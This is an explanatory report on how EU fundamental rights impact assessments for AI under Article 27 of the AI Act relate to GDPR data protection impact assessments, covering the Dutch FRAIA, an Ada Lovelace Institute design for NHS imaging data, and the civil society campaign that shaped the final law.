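# Civil society and human rights bodies on separate fundamental rights impact assessments for AI

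## Data protection assessments and rights assessments before the AI Act

A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is an organisation's study of how an AI system could affect people's fundamental rights, made before the organisation uses the system. In the European Union these are the rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include privacy and data protection but also equal treatment, social security, good administration and access to a court. Article 27 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires a FRIA from some of the organisations that use high-risk AI systems. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has imposed a partly overlapping duty, which requires organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before they handle personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. Much of the debate about the FRIA concerns whether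 the DPIA already serves the same purpose.

Five organisations appear often in that argument. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), based in The Hague, works on the laws that govern associations, protest and civic life. European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a Brussels network of digital rights groups. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit with offices in Berlin and Zurich, investigates automated decision-making. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute founded by the Nuffield Foundation, studies data and AI. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI) links nearly 50 independent public bodies that protect and promote human rights in their countries.

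An example helps distinguish the assessments. A city buys an AI system that scores each income support claim for the likelihood of fraud. Staff investigate claims with high scores before paying them. Under the AI Act, the city is the deployer and the company that developed the system is the provider.

### The data protection impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires a DPIA where processing personal data is likely to create "a high risk to the rights and freedoms of natural persons". The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must complete the assessment before processing starts. Here the controller is the city, even if the provider runs the software.

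A data protection assessment is always required for large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records, large-scale systematic monitoring of public places, and systematic, extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The city's scoring probably falls under the rule on automated evaluation. Having a caseworker sign each decision would not obviously change that, since the rule covers decisions "based" on the evaluation and does not require them to be fully automated.

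For less clear cases, the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, then the joint advisory body of Europe's data protection authorities, set out nine criteria in its *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017). It advised that processing which meets two of them will usually need a DPIA. The city meets at least four: it scores people, it uses the scores in decisions with legal effects, claimants depend on the body that holds their data, and the processing can prevent them from getting a service.

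Article 35(7) sets four minimum contents. "Data subjects" are the people whose data the controller processes.

| Required content | What the city would write |
|---|---|
| A systematic description of the processing and its purposes | Which data it takes from claim forms and other registers, how the system produces a score, what staff do with it |
| An assessment of necessity and proportionality | Why it needs a score at all, and whether random checks or fewer data would serve |
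| An assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of data subjects | What could happen to claimants, from a leaked file to a wrongly stopped payment |
| The measures to address those risks | Security, human review, routes for complaint and correction |

The city must also ask its data protection officer for advice and, "where appropriate", seek the views of claimants or their representatives. If the city decides not to seek those views, the Working Party expects it to record why. The city has no duty to publish the result.

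Under Article 36, the controller must consult the data protection authority only after a DPIA indicates a high risk that the controller's own measures do not reduce, which the Working Party's guidelines call a high "residual" risk. The authority then has up to eight weeks, which it can extend by six, to give written advice, and it can also use its enforcement powers. A city that considers its own safeguards sufficient therefore does not consult the authority under this rule.

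Article 36(5) of the GDPR allows national law to require consultation and prior authorisation for tasks in the public interest, including social protection such as benefits. But under Article 35(10), the city may not need its own DPIA if a law regulates the specific processing and legislators assessed its data protection effects when they adopted the law. The Working Party was wary of this exemption because legislators may not yet have the system's technical details.

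These rules may become more uniform under the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to amend EU digital law. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would have the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which succeeded the Working Party, draw up EU-wide lists of processing that does and does not need a DPIA, along with a common template and method. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, welcomed the common lists and templates.

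### "Rights and freedoms"

The later dispute arises from inconsistent wording in Article 35 of the GDPR. The duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) applies when processing is likely to pose a high risk to "rights and freedoms", with no limit on which ones. The controller must then assess the impact of the processing "on the protection of personal data", but the list of minimum contents refers again to "rights and freedoms". A lawyer could therefore argue from the same article that a DPIA covers all of a person's rights, or that it is mainly about data.

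The Working Party took a middle position, reading the phrase as primarily concerning data protection and privacy but adding that it "may also involve" other fundamental rights, such as free speech, freedom of movement and the prohibition of discrimination. Its examples do not include social security or good administration, the rights closest to a benefit claim, though the list is not exhaustive. The guidelines allow a wide assessment but do not clearly require one.

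Nine years later, the official form leaves the same latitude. Several fields in the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) call for impacts on data subjects' "rights and freedoms", but the only rights with rows of their own are those in the GDPR, such as access, correction and erasure. The part on accidents and abuse must cover at least the threats of illegitimate access to data, unwanted changes and loss. The city could fill in every field and record that its system flags single mothers more often than other claimants, or record the danger of a hack instead. The template is voluntary. EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) opened it to public comment until 9 June 2026, after which national authorities are to adopt it as their standard or align their own forms with it.

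Even on the widest reading, a DPIA is required only when personal data is processed. If the city used only neighbourhood statistics to decide where to send its inspectors, residents of the chosen districts could face more suspicion than others, and the GDPR might never apply.

### The human rights impact assessment

The human rights impact assessment (HRIA) developed outside data protection, as a way to scrutinise business projects. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, legal scholar Mantelero (2024) describes it as a process for identifying, understanding, assessing and addressing the harm that projects and activities do to the enjoyment of human rights. The paper cites cases including a mine in Eritrea and a travel company's business in India. An HRIA starts from the people affected and their rights, so it applies whether or not anyone processed their data.

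Its main source is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles say that every company, whatever its size or sector, should have a process to identify, prevent and mitigate its effects on human rights and to account for how it deals with them. They are not legally binding on companies, but they include a way to rank harms by severity, based on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and remediability (how far it can be put right). ENNHRI wants FRIAs to rank harms in the same way.

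In the city's case, a wrongly stopped payment is grave if the claimant has no savings, and the scope of the harm grows with every claim the system scores. An assessor could easily misjudge remediability. The city can pay the arrears three months later, and its books will then show no error, but a family that has lost its flat will not get it back through the late payment.

Severity counts for more than likelihood in this method. ENNHRI explains that a very severe harm deserves priority even if it is improbable. Data protection practice is similar on this point. A note in the EDPB template allows a controller to treat a risk as unacceptable because of its severity alone, however unlikely the event is.

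The Danish Institute for Human Rights, Denmark's national human rights institution, is one of the main sources of HRIA guidance. It built a compliance tool with a database of more than 350 questions and 1,000 indicators, and later wrote guidance on assessing digital activities. It has since produced a guide to the FRIA with ECNL.

Mantelero points out that companies have mostly used HRIAs after a crisis and remain free to choose which recommendations to adopt. By contrast, deployers covered by the AI Act's FRIA requirement must carry out the assessment before using a system, and must prevent or mitigate the risks they find. In those respects the FRIA is closer to the DPIA, but it takes its breadth from the HRIA.

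### One assessment or two

People who call for "one assessment" or "two" can have quite different arrangements in mind.

With a merged assessment, the city has one legal duty and writes one document, a DPIA whose section on risks also covers discrimination, social security and anything else that seems relevant. This takes little extra work, but the city must do it only when the GDPR requires a DPIA, and it does not have to show that it considered any particular right outside data protection.

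The city could instead meet two legal duties in one exercise. One team would describe the system once, check separately whether each duty applies, and answer the questions for each. The 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* follows this design. It begins with a shared description of the project and its AI system, followed by separate tests of whether the organisation needs a DPIA and whether it needs a FRIA.

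The third and worst organised possibility is to carry out two unconnected assessments. The data protection officer writes a DPIA and the welfare department separately writes a FRIA. They describe the same system twice, perhaps inconsistently, and neither learns what the other found.

The complaint that a FRIA duplicates the DPIA is much weaker when the two are done jointly than when they are unconnected, because the extra work is then mostly answering the additional questions. A separate, or stand-alone, assessment has its own legal duty, trigger and content, and it keeps all three when a city carries it out together with a DPIA. ENNHRI takes this view, asking for coherence between the two and regarding the DPIA as a useful complement that cannot replace a FRIA. Its practical concern about joint work is that organisations, to save effort, may leave all of it to the data protection officer,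 who may know little about other rights.

During the drafting of the AI Act, some argued that all fundamental rights should be assessed within the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), because Article 35 of the GDPR made a separate fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) unnecessary. Mantelero replies that an assessor who examines every right through a DPIA ends up justifying decisions in data protection terms, which hides the reasoning about the other rights. Mantelero also argues, relying on earlier work with Maria Samantha Esposito, that DPIAs give those other rights minimal attention in practice. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights provided independent evidence of this.

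### What organisations did before they used AI

For *Getting the Future Right* (2020), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) asked organisations how they tested their AI systems. The report draws on 91 interviews with public officials and company staff in selected member states, and on ten with legal experts and experts from oversight bodies and non-governmental organisations. The research focused on social benefits, predictive policing, health services and targeted advertising.

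Nearly all the systems had been tested in some way, but the tests were mainly technical or concerned data protection, and rarely covered other rights. Most interviewees reported a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), but they usually discussed other rights only when the interviewer raised them. Although many knew that AI could discriminate, none described a formal, in-depth test for discrimination. An employee of an Estonian company said that the testers "looked at whether the system is profitable" and had not really looked at the legal aspects.

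In a case resembling the city's, a group of lawyers, data protection specialists, compensation specialists and accountants made a general impact assessment before an organisation automated the granting of social benefits. As FRA describes it, the group included nobody who represented claimants. The organisation then extended the system to all negative decisions and later to decisions that ended payments, until it made about 95% of decisions automatically. The interviewee felt sure that no risks remained.

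Some DPIAs in predictive policing covered the underlying architecture but left out the AI tool. An interviewee in financial services believed that a DPIA applied to the data and not to the machine learning system. A municipal official could not check a model for fairness because data protection rules barred access to the necessary data, so protecting one right made it harder to protect another.

The 91 interviews cannot show how common any of this was across Europe, and the interviewees were describing their own work. They do show that a broadly worded DPIA duty had not led these organisations to examine rights broadly. Whether a second duty would have done so is unclear. Some of them misunderstood the duty they already had, and a defender of the merged assessment could reasonably ask for better DPIA guidance first. FRA accepted that a DPIA could in principle address wider rights, but questioned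 how far it could do so, given its legal scope and the expertise of the people who work with it. It advised EU legislators to consider requiring public and private bodies to assess the full range of rights before using any AI system.

The Dutch government already had a working model while the AI Act was under negotiation. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), usually called the FRAIA in English and the IAMA in Dutch, is a long set of questions for public bodies that plan to develop, buy or use an algorithm. It has four parts:

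- **Why:** the city defines the problem, its objectives and its legal basis, and explains why an algorithm would work better than a process without one. It has to be concrete. One of the ministry's sample objectives is a staff cut of four full-time posts.
- **What:** the team examines the data that go in, then the algorithm itself, including its accuracy and whether anyone can explain its results.
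- **How:** the team settles what staff will do with the scores, and who will supervise them.
- **Fundamental rights:** the team identifies the rights that the system infringes, any specific legislation, the seriousness of the interference and whether the city can justify it. If it cannot, the team looks for mitigating measures or alternatives and goes through the process again.

Legal advisers, project leaders and people who know the field are meant to take part throughout the FRAIA discussion, while the ministry's chart of roles assigns the data protection officer to only one part. The ministry says a DPIA cannot replace the FRAIA, because a DPIA is primarily about personal data and is not always necessary. It also encourages teams to carry answers over from one to the other, so a city that has defined its objectives for the DPIA can reuse them in the FRAIA. This is the joint exercise in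 practice, except that the ministry offered the FRAIA as a tool for discussion and decision-making, whereas the DPIA was already law.

There is little evidence that the FRAIA has changed a decision. ENNHRI wrote in 2025 that Rotterdam's assessment had found that a fraud detection system should not be used, because of doubts that it could be transparent and lawful enough. If so, a rights assessment stopped a system much like the one in the example. But ENNHRI gives the case one sentence and links to a magazine article, not the assessment itself. The account still needs confirmation from the city's own records or a second source.

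## The Ada Lovelace Institute's impact assessment for NHS imaging data, 2021 to 2022

Under the Dutch FRAIA, the public body that wants to use an algorithm also judges its own answers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) describes a different design for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. A committee would judge the answers and could withhold the medical images the applicant needed to train or test an AI system.

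An algorithmic impact assessment is carried out before an algorithmic system is used, to assess its possible effects on society. The AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, proposed a detailed version for public agencies in 2018. By 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute knew of only one in operation, in Canada. Federal officials there answer 60 questions online about a planned system and receive an impact score. They had published only four completed assessments.

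### The commission

The project began with the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Memorandum of understanding (MoU) for algorithmic impact assessment project* (2021), a 22 February agreement with NHSX, the government unit that then ran the NHS AI Lab. The Department of Health and Social Care funded the work with a £66,000 grant, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *NMIP algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), the user guide for applicants.

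The National Medical Imaging Platform (NMIP) would have been a large collection of chest X-rays, MRI scans and CT scans, which the Lab was considering building. It would have extended the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database, which the NHS set up early in the pandemic. Companies and academic researchers would have had to complete the assessment to get images for carrying out research, training a new product or testing an existing one. The platform was still a proposal when the Institute published the assessment's design.

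The researchers reviewed the literature, held 20 interviews and studied documents from the teams behind the platform and the COVID-19 database. Their interviewees included NHS staff, clinicians and developers who might apply for images. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes the work as a case study in designing an assessment. The researchers did not test the process on a real application, so the institute's figures for hours and costs are estimates.

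### One application in seven steps

Suppose a start-up is developing software that sorts chest X-rays by whether they show signs of disease, and wants to train it further on the platform's images.

The assessment starts with a reflexive exercise, in which the project team examines its own assumptions. The project lead runs a two- to three-hour meeting, and a notetaker spends another hour or two writing the answers into a standard template. The team describes the system and the people it affects, and works through common problems such as surveillance, misuse and unequal treatment. It then imagines the best and worst cases, lists the possible harms and proposes ways to reduce them. It also considers how important, urgent, difficult and detectable each harm is. At this stage, only the team can decide to drop the application.

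The worst case has to cover the software working as designed as well as failing. This matters for chest X-rays, where a 2021 study cited by the Institute found that AI models underdiagnosed patients from marginalised groups. A good average accuracy score could easily hide this problem. Unlike the Canadian officials, the start-up does not calculate an overall score, because the Institute wanted teams to think about a wider range of effects rather than reduce them to a total.

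The second step is application filtering. The start-up sends its template to the platform's Data Access Committee, the NHS body that would decide who can use the images. An administrator asks for any missing information and declines the application if it is very incomplete. Committee members without a conflict of interest then judge its scientific and technical quality. They also check that the start-up completed the exercise in plain language and that its answers reveal no unacceptable impact that would put patients or clinicians at severe risk. They can reject the application on any of these grounds or invite the start-up to a workshop.

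That last check gives start-ups a reason to play down severe dangers, because one that describes such a danger candidly could be rejected at this point while a less candid competitor passes. The next step partly makes up for this, because people outside the team start looking for harms.

For the participatory workshop, the NHS AI Lab recruits a paid panel of 25 to 30 patients and members of the public, including people from groups that such exercises often miss. Between 8 and 12 of them spend three hours discussing the start-up's software. The developers explain it in plain English and take questions, then mostly listen while the panellists suggest possible harms and vote on which matter most. At least one independent expert helps the panellists. A rapporteur from the Lab writes up the discussion, and the panellists check the account. The panellists do not decide on the application.

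In an earlier version of the design, applicants would have run these workshops themselves. The Institute dropped this plan after the interviews because small developers lacked the money and had trouble finding participants. One asked, "Why would they want to talk to us?" The Institute also worried that applicants would play down what panellists told them. Its instructions still allow a researcher from the applicant's own organisation to lead the discussion, as long as that person stays impartial, which seems to bring back the risk that feedback will be played down.

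In the fourth step, synthesis, the start-up returns to its template. For example, if panellists feared that busy radiologists would stop looking at scans the software had marked as normal, the team might propose that radiologists also review a random sample of those scans. Panellists comment on the plan over two to four weeks and can tell the committee whether they find the system acceptable. The start-up does not have to change its software at this stage, but if it ignores the workshop in its template, that will look bad beside the rapporteur's account.

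The committee compares the template with the rapporteur's account when it makes the data access decision, the fifth step. It has at least 11 members, including an independent chair, academics from several fields, two patient representatives and two people from the Lab, and it decides by majority vote. Among other things, members consider whether a patient would find the start-up's plans reasonable. They can ask for more work or refuse access if the template and the account differ significantly. They can also refuse if the team did the assessment badly or the project crosses a legal or ethical red line.

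If the start-up succeeds, it has two weeks to add replies to the committee's concerns. The Lab then publishes the completed template on the platform's website, with a contact for questions. Access has already been decided by then. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's user guide, the Lab would have to publish only successful applications, although the committee could release anonymised observations about the others. Some interviewees had raised the risk of legal liability if the Lab published failed applications. The public would therefore see a refused start-up's assessment only if the start-up chose to release it, even though refusals would be some of the best evidence that the process prevents harm.

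In the last step, iteration, the start-up revises its assessment when the software or its use changes significantly, and reviews it after two years in any case. The committee can make a revision a condition of keeping access to the images, so the start-up could lose it, though that would not undo the training it had already done. Once hospitals use the product, the process relies on the medical devices regulator to monitor harm.

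### Problems the design left open

The Institute lists seven "operational questions" for anyone who wants to adopt the method. Several concern who would do the work. Environmental impact assessment has consultants for hire, regulators with legal powers and established standards, but the Institute's researchers found nothing comparable for algorithms. The NHS could rely on an access committee. Elsewhere, developers might have to assess themselves, which the Institute accepts only as a short-term solution because it removes most of the independence. Applicants also need others to do some of the groundwork. The start-up cannot judge the risk of bias if it does not know where the images came from, so the Institute advised the Lab to document the dataset.

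A public workshop can be a token gesture unless panellists are free to criticise and developers have to respond. A national collection could also attract many applications, which would make it hard to hold a workshop for each project. The Lab suggested sending only some projects to a workshop, but the Institute advised against this at first because the committee would have to guess which projects were riskiest before patients had discussed any of them.

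Paying the panel for a batch of five applications would cost an estimated £13,800 to £20,700, plus £5,000 to £7,000 for recruitment and administration. The pay estimate is probably too high because it assumes all 30 panellists attend all five workshops, although the design needs no more than 12 at each. Paying people only for the work they did could cut that pay by more than half. Staff time would be extra. The start-up would spend three to five hours on the first exercise, then about six on the workshop and revisions.

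A team that knows its assessment will be published may write it for public relations. A team might also record serious harms and carry on regardless, or use a poor assessment to justify a project. These last two dangers exist for a DPIA or a FRIA too. The committee can stop a team from carrying on despite serious harms by refusing it access to the data. Preventing the misuse of a poor assessment depends on whether the committee's members can recognise one, and the Institute notes that such committees have tended to concentrate on privacy.

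### Its place beside the DPIA

The start-up would also submit a DPIA. The Ada Lovelace Institute tells applicants that the new assessment does not replace the DPIA or the regulator's classification of medical devices. The Institute intends the assessment to address three gaps in the existing checks: public participation, effects on society, and a standard public record.

The DPIA covers the start-up's handling of personal data, the device regulator looks at safety and performance, and the health service's evidence standards concern clinical effectiveness and cost. The new assessment covers whether the software would serve some patients worse than others or change how radiologists work. It mostly leaves privacy to the DPIA, and the Institute would add privacy questions only if the Lab let some applicants skip the DPIA. The two assessments are separate, but the same committee reads both, which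 limits the duplication that critics of the FRIA complain about.

The contrast with the DPIA depends on a narrow view of what a DPIA covers. The Ada Lovelace Institute generally treats the DPIA as a check on data privacy, although one passage describes its focus as the individual's fundamental rights. On the wider reading of Article 35, a good DPIA would also identify unequal treatment of patients. The differences in procedure are harder to dismiss, because the GDPR does not require a public panel or publication, and it seldom requires a decision from outside the organisation.

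The design is limited as a model for the FRIA because it is not built around legal rights. The start-up would consider harms and benefits but, unlike a Dutch public body using the FRAIA, it would not go through a list of rights or test whether an interference with one was justified.

The assessment also applies to developers who want data, whereas the AI Act makes deployers responsible for the FRIA. A hospital that later bought the software would not have to complete it, even though whether a system works can depend on local conditions. The Institute gives the example of an eye-scanning tool in Thailand that caused delays in clinics with poor lighting or unreliable internet.

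No statute required the assessment. The committee could refuse access to NHS images, but a start-up with another source of X-rays could skip the assessment. The Institute acknowledged that researchers at Data & Society, a New York institute, consider a legal mandate a necessary part of such assessments, but it relied instead on the committee's control over data. It also warned that the committee would have no statutory basis and would depend on NHS funding.

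### The trial and the platform

The UK government announced a trial of the assessment on the day the Institute published its report. In *UK to pilot world-leading approach to improve ethical adoption of AI*, it promised that the NHS would use the assessment when granting access to the COVID-19 database and the proposed platform. It called this a world first that would help to "eradicate biases in algorithms", a much larger claim than the Institute had made for the untested process.

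The trial began in spring 2022, according to the NHS AI Lab's slides *Embedding participatory approaches to AI ethics in healthcare* (October 2022), which include no results. NHS England's web page *Governing the use of data for AI*, last edited in February 2026, has a notice that the programme is complete, but its text still describes the trial as under way. The only further reading it lists on the assessment is the report, user guide and template from 2022.

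No evaluation of the trial appears to be public, so it is unknown how many applicants completed the assessment, whether any of them changed a system because of it, or whether the committee refused anyone. The Institute had asked for an evaluation of whether developers considered more impacts, whether affected people took part, and whether harm decreased.

The platform seems to have remained a plan. NHS England's undated page *AI Imaging* still says the NHS is "looking to" extend the COVID-19 database, and there is no public sign that the larger collection ever opened to applicants.

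Digital Health News' *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m* reports that the Lab's budget fell from a promised £250 million to £139 million. The cut may have contributed to the end of the trial or the platform, but this is unproven, and the article does not suggest it. NHS England commissioned an evaluation of the Lab, which the University of Edinburgh published in April 2025, according to Digital Health News' *Evaluation of NHS AI Lab calls for national support for AI initiatives* (2025). It examined whether the programme as a whole had achieved its aims, a much broader question than whether this assessment changed what developers built.

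## The campaign for a separate rights assessment in the AI Act, 2021 to 2024

The NHS design relied on a committee that could withhold images, but campaigners in Brussels wanted a legal duty that would apply wherever an organisation got its data or software. The European Commission's draft AI Act of 21 April 2021 did not require organisations using AI systems, which it called "users" and the final law calls deployers, to assess how a system would affect people's rights in the place where they meant to use it. The draft placed most duties on providers, who would usually check their own systems. Users had to follow the provider's instructions, feed in relevant data, monitor the results, and use the provider's information in a DPIA where the GDPR already required one.

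### The demand and its first drafts

EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and seven other groups responded with a joint statement, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), dated 30 November. One of its nine goals was a FRIA before each deployment of a high-risk system. Users would name the groups the system was likely to affect, then assess its effects on rights, accessibility for people with disabilities, the environment and the wider public interest. They would upload the results to a public EU database, which in the Commission's draft listed high-risk systems but not who used them or why.

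The statement had 114 signatories at first. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* lists 115, and later coalition papers give 123, presumably because more groups joined.

Proposed legal text followed in 2022 in EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, which AlgorithmWatch, ECNL and six other groups helped to draft. It was a working draft, and several amendments still had the same placeholder text, but Article 29b, on fundamental rights impact assessments, was complete. The groups mainly argued that a provider cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use its product. For example, a facial authentication system could meet all the Act's technical requirements and still lead to disproportionate surveillance in a particular shopping centre. They also objected to making large technology companies responsible for identifying risks to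 rights, regardless of whether those companies had the expertise or interest to do so.

Article 29b would have bound every user of a listed high-risk system. Equality bodies, consumer agencies, data protection authorities and the social partners (employers and trade unions) would have had six weeks to comment. A user that could not find adequate ways to reduce the risks would have been barred from using the system, and one that went ahead with it would have had to publish the results of the assessment.

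Under paragraph 6, a user that already had to carry out a DPIA would do the rights assessment "in conjunction" with it and publish the rights assessment as an addendum. The coalition was therefore asking for a separate duty that would apply even where the GDPR did not, with the two assessments linked where both were required.

Parliament did not take up the idea at first. Its two lead committees published a draft report in April 2022 that would have made public authorities register their high-risk systems. In *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*, the coalition welcomed the register but criticised the committees for leaving out the FRIA. In the Netherlands, by contrast, members of parliament had voted for mandatory assessments. A separate edition of EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* quotes Alexandra van Huffelen, then the Dutch digitalisation minister, asking in March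 2022 whether developers' risk checks and deployers' privacy assessments were enough.

Parliament had changed its mind by June 2023, when it adopted a negotiating position with a new Article 29a requiring a FRIA for nearly all the listed systems. Parts of the article match the coalition's draft word for word, including the requirement for "a clear outline of the intended geographic and temporal scope" of use. The campaign plainly influenced the text, although Parliament softened the coalition's draft by making consultation optional for small and medium-sized companies and requiring publication from fewer organisations.

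Parliament then had to agree a final text with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Campaigners repeated their demand during the negotiations, in a joint statement in July 2023 and a letter in September.

### The redundancy objection

Opponents of the FRIA argued that other rules made it unnecessary. According to Lawrence-Archer's *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act* (2023), they said that DPIAs would cover risks to rights, that providers would manage those risks under Article 9 of the draft Act, and that Articles 61 to 63 would require providers to report serious incidents and allow authorities to monitor the market.

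It is hard to establish who made this case. Lawrence-Archer reports it second-hand, and Mantelero responds to it without saying who made it. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, records that member states in the Council contested Parliament's amendment, but not their reasons. The evidence about industry comes from a later dispute. According to ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), some industry actors proposed removing the FRIA when the EU reopened the Act in 2025 and 2026. All these accounts come from campaigners or scholars, and the opponents may have had a stronger argument than their critics describe.

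The objection has some scholarly support. *Practical fundamental rights impact assessments* starts from the premise that the GDPR already requires organisations to consider an AI system's risks to fundamental rights in a DPIA. The weakness it identifies is in the guidance, which has concentrated on data protection. It proposes a method in four phases:

1. Define the system's purposes and tasks, and who is responsible for what.
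2. Assess the risks in its development.
3. Justify why any possible infringement of rights is proportionate.
4. Adopt measures to reduce the risks.

If this is right, regulators could fix much of the problem by explaining the existing duty better. Even Mantelero, who defends the FRIA, suggests going back to the DPIA and making full use of its fundamental rights component if member states fail to set adequate penalties for breaches of Article 27.

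### The AWO opinion

Lawrence-Archer's paper is the most detailed reply to the redundancy objection. It is a legal opinion that AWO, a law firm and consultancy specialising in data rights, wrote for Avaaz, an online campaign network that supported the FRIA. Several of the opinion's factual claims begin with "we are instructed", which means they came from Avaaz.

Lawrence-Archer's clearest argument relies on the GDPR applying only to personal data. In one example, police feed fully anonymised crime statistics into an AI system that allocates patrols to neighbourhoods. The system sends more officers to the neighbourhoods with the most arrests that led to convictions for minor drug possession. The police have patrolled these neighbourhoods heavily for years, and ethnic minorities make up a larger share of residents there than nationally. The extra patrols threaten the residents' rights to liberty,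 dignity and equal treatment. Yet the system uses no personal data, so the GDPR requires no DPIA, however broadly a lawyer reads "rights and freedoms".

The example shows a gap in the GDPR that a FRIA might not fill. Parliament's Article 29a applied only to uses on the Act's high-risk list. The law enforcement entries on the final list concern tools that assess individuals or evidence, such as lie detectors and systems that estimate whether someone will reoffend. A system that ranks neighbourhoods does not clearly fit any of them. Another of Lawrence-Archer's examples, a railway that uses AI to raise fares at busy times, also seems to have no clear place on the list. The coalition had made a similar point in 2022, warning that Parliament's proposed ban on predictive policing would arguably miss systems aimed at places.

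The GDPR and the AI Act also define high risk differently. Lawrence-Archer points out that software for scheduling job interviews would be high-risk under the draft Act, because employers use it in recruitment, but would probably not need a DPIA. This is a weak reason for a second assessment, since scheduling software is unlikely to do much harm. The final Act also lets providers exempt listed systems that pose no significant risk. Lawrence-Archer's other example, a safety component in personal watercraft, would not have needed a FRIA under Article 29a, because that article excluded AI built into regulated products.

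The argument about practice is more persuasive. Lawrence-Archer accepts that a DPIA arguably should cover fundamental rights, then examines the official guidance for organisations. The French data protection authority's example of a risk is a competitor bribing an employee to get at customer files. The Irish authority lists improper disclosure and keeping data too long, but not discrimination by an algorithm. A Dutch government page describes the DPIA as a way to prevent privacy breaches. An official who followed this advice could easily produce a DPIA about data security.

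Lawrence-Archer acknowledges that three pieces of guidance are a small sample, and they show what regulators emphasise, not what organisations write in their DPIAs. Few organisations publish their DPIAs, no central collection exists, and courts and regulators have rarely examined their contents. Lawrence-Archer therefore concedes that it is "not possible to conclusively demonstrate" that DPIAs overlook fundamental rights. The claim that thorough DPIAs are uncommon came from the client. FRA's interviews support this claim but are not conclusive either.

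Lawrence-Archer also writes that if the risks found in an assessment cannot be managed, the GDPR leaves it to the data protection authority to intervene, whereas Article 29a would have required the deployer not to use the system. Mantelero reads the GDPR more strictly, as forbidding processing that leaves a high risk to rights unless other interests justify it. On that reading, the main difference is that Article 29a stated the prohibition explicitly.

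The other two parts of the redundancy objection are easier to answer. Incident reports are made only after harm has happened, and Article 9 applies to providers, who may not know how their customers will use a system. Lawrence-Archer imagines a system that predicts how well someone solves problems. A games company could use it to set a new player's starting level, and a government department could use it to sort job applicants. The provider could test the software thoroughly without learning which applicants the department would turn away.

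### What Article 27 kept and dropped

The final Act became law in 2024 with a considerably reduced FRIA. The table compares the coalition's draft and Parliament's version with the official 2024 wording, as given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*.

| | Coalition's Article 29b (2022) | Parliament's Article 29a (2023) | Final Article 27 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Every user of a listed high-risk system, for each new deployment | Every deployer of a listed system except in critical infrastructure, at first use | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance; same exception, at first use |
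| Content | Purpose, place and period of use; legality; effects on rights, marginalised people, the environment and the public interest; steps to reduce harm and their likely effectiveness | Similar, but with no separate point on the public interest; adds human oversight, complaints and redress; requires a "detailed plan" to reduce harm | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system; affected groups; specific risks of harm to them; human oversight; measures if risks materialise, including complaints |
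| Consultation | Public authorities, equality and consumer bodies, social partners, and representatives of groups at particular risk; six weeks for bodies to respond | Similar bodies and, as far as possible, representatives of affected people; six weeks; optional for small and medium-sized companies | None |
| Publication | Results in the EU database | Summary from public authorities and the largest online platforms | None under Article 27; the deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority |
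| Duty not to deploy | Yes, without adequate steps to reduce the risks | Yes, without a detailed plan to reduce the risks; the deployer must also inform the provider and the authority | None stated |
| Link to the DPIA | Joint exercise, with the rights assessment as a published addendum | Joint exercise, with the DPIA as a published addendum | The FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already meets any of its requirements |

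The largest cut was to the number of organisations covered. Ranking job applicants with AI is a high-risk use, and both earlier drafts would have required a private company that does this to carry out a FRIA. Article 27 does not, although it does require one from a bank that uses AI to score borrowers. Mantelero attributes the narrower scope to pressure from the Council and the Commission.

Other parts of the Act require some FRIA summaries to be published. Under Article 49, public authorities must register their use of most listed high-risk systems in the EU database, and Annex VIII requires the entry to include a summary of the FRIA. Police, migration and border authorities register in a section closed to the public, without the summary. Banks and insurers do not have to register their use, so these rules give someone refused a loan no right to look up a summary of the assessment, though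 someone refused a public benefit may be able to.

The Act's notification duty goes further than the GDPR's. In most cases, a deployer must send its assessment results to the market surveillance authority even if it thinks it has dealt with every risk. Mantelero thinks this may make deployers take the assessment more seriously. But the Act sets no specific fine for breaching Article 27. Member states decide the penalties and can limit fines on public bodies, which are the main organisations the article covers.

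Article 27 dropped compulsory consultation and the explicit duty not to deploy, two of the differences from the DPIA that Lawrence-Archer had stressed. It instead requires measures "in the case of the materialisation of those risks", which a deployer could take to mean a plan for handling complaints after something has gone wrong. Mantelero rejects that reading, arguing that a risk materialises as soon as an organisation designs a use that could harm people. For example, a public body that plans a chatbot to explain family law has already created the risk of wrong advice and must act before launch. Mantelero's interpretation fits the purpose of an assessment made in advance, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of the words.

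Mantelero similarly argues that deployers must include a mitigation plan and a reference to vulnerable groups, even though the text omits both, because an assessment without them would not protect rights properly. Mantelero considers the omissions a mistaken attempt to lighten the work, since deployers now have to figure out the full requirements themselves.

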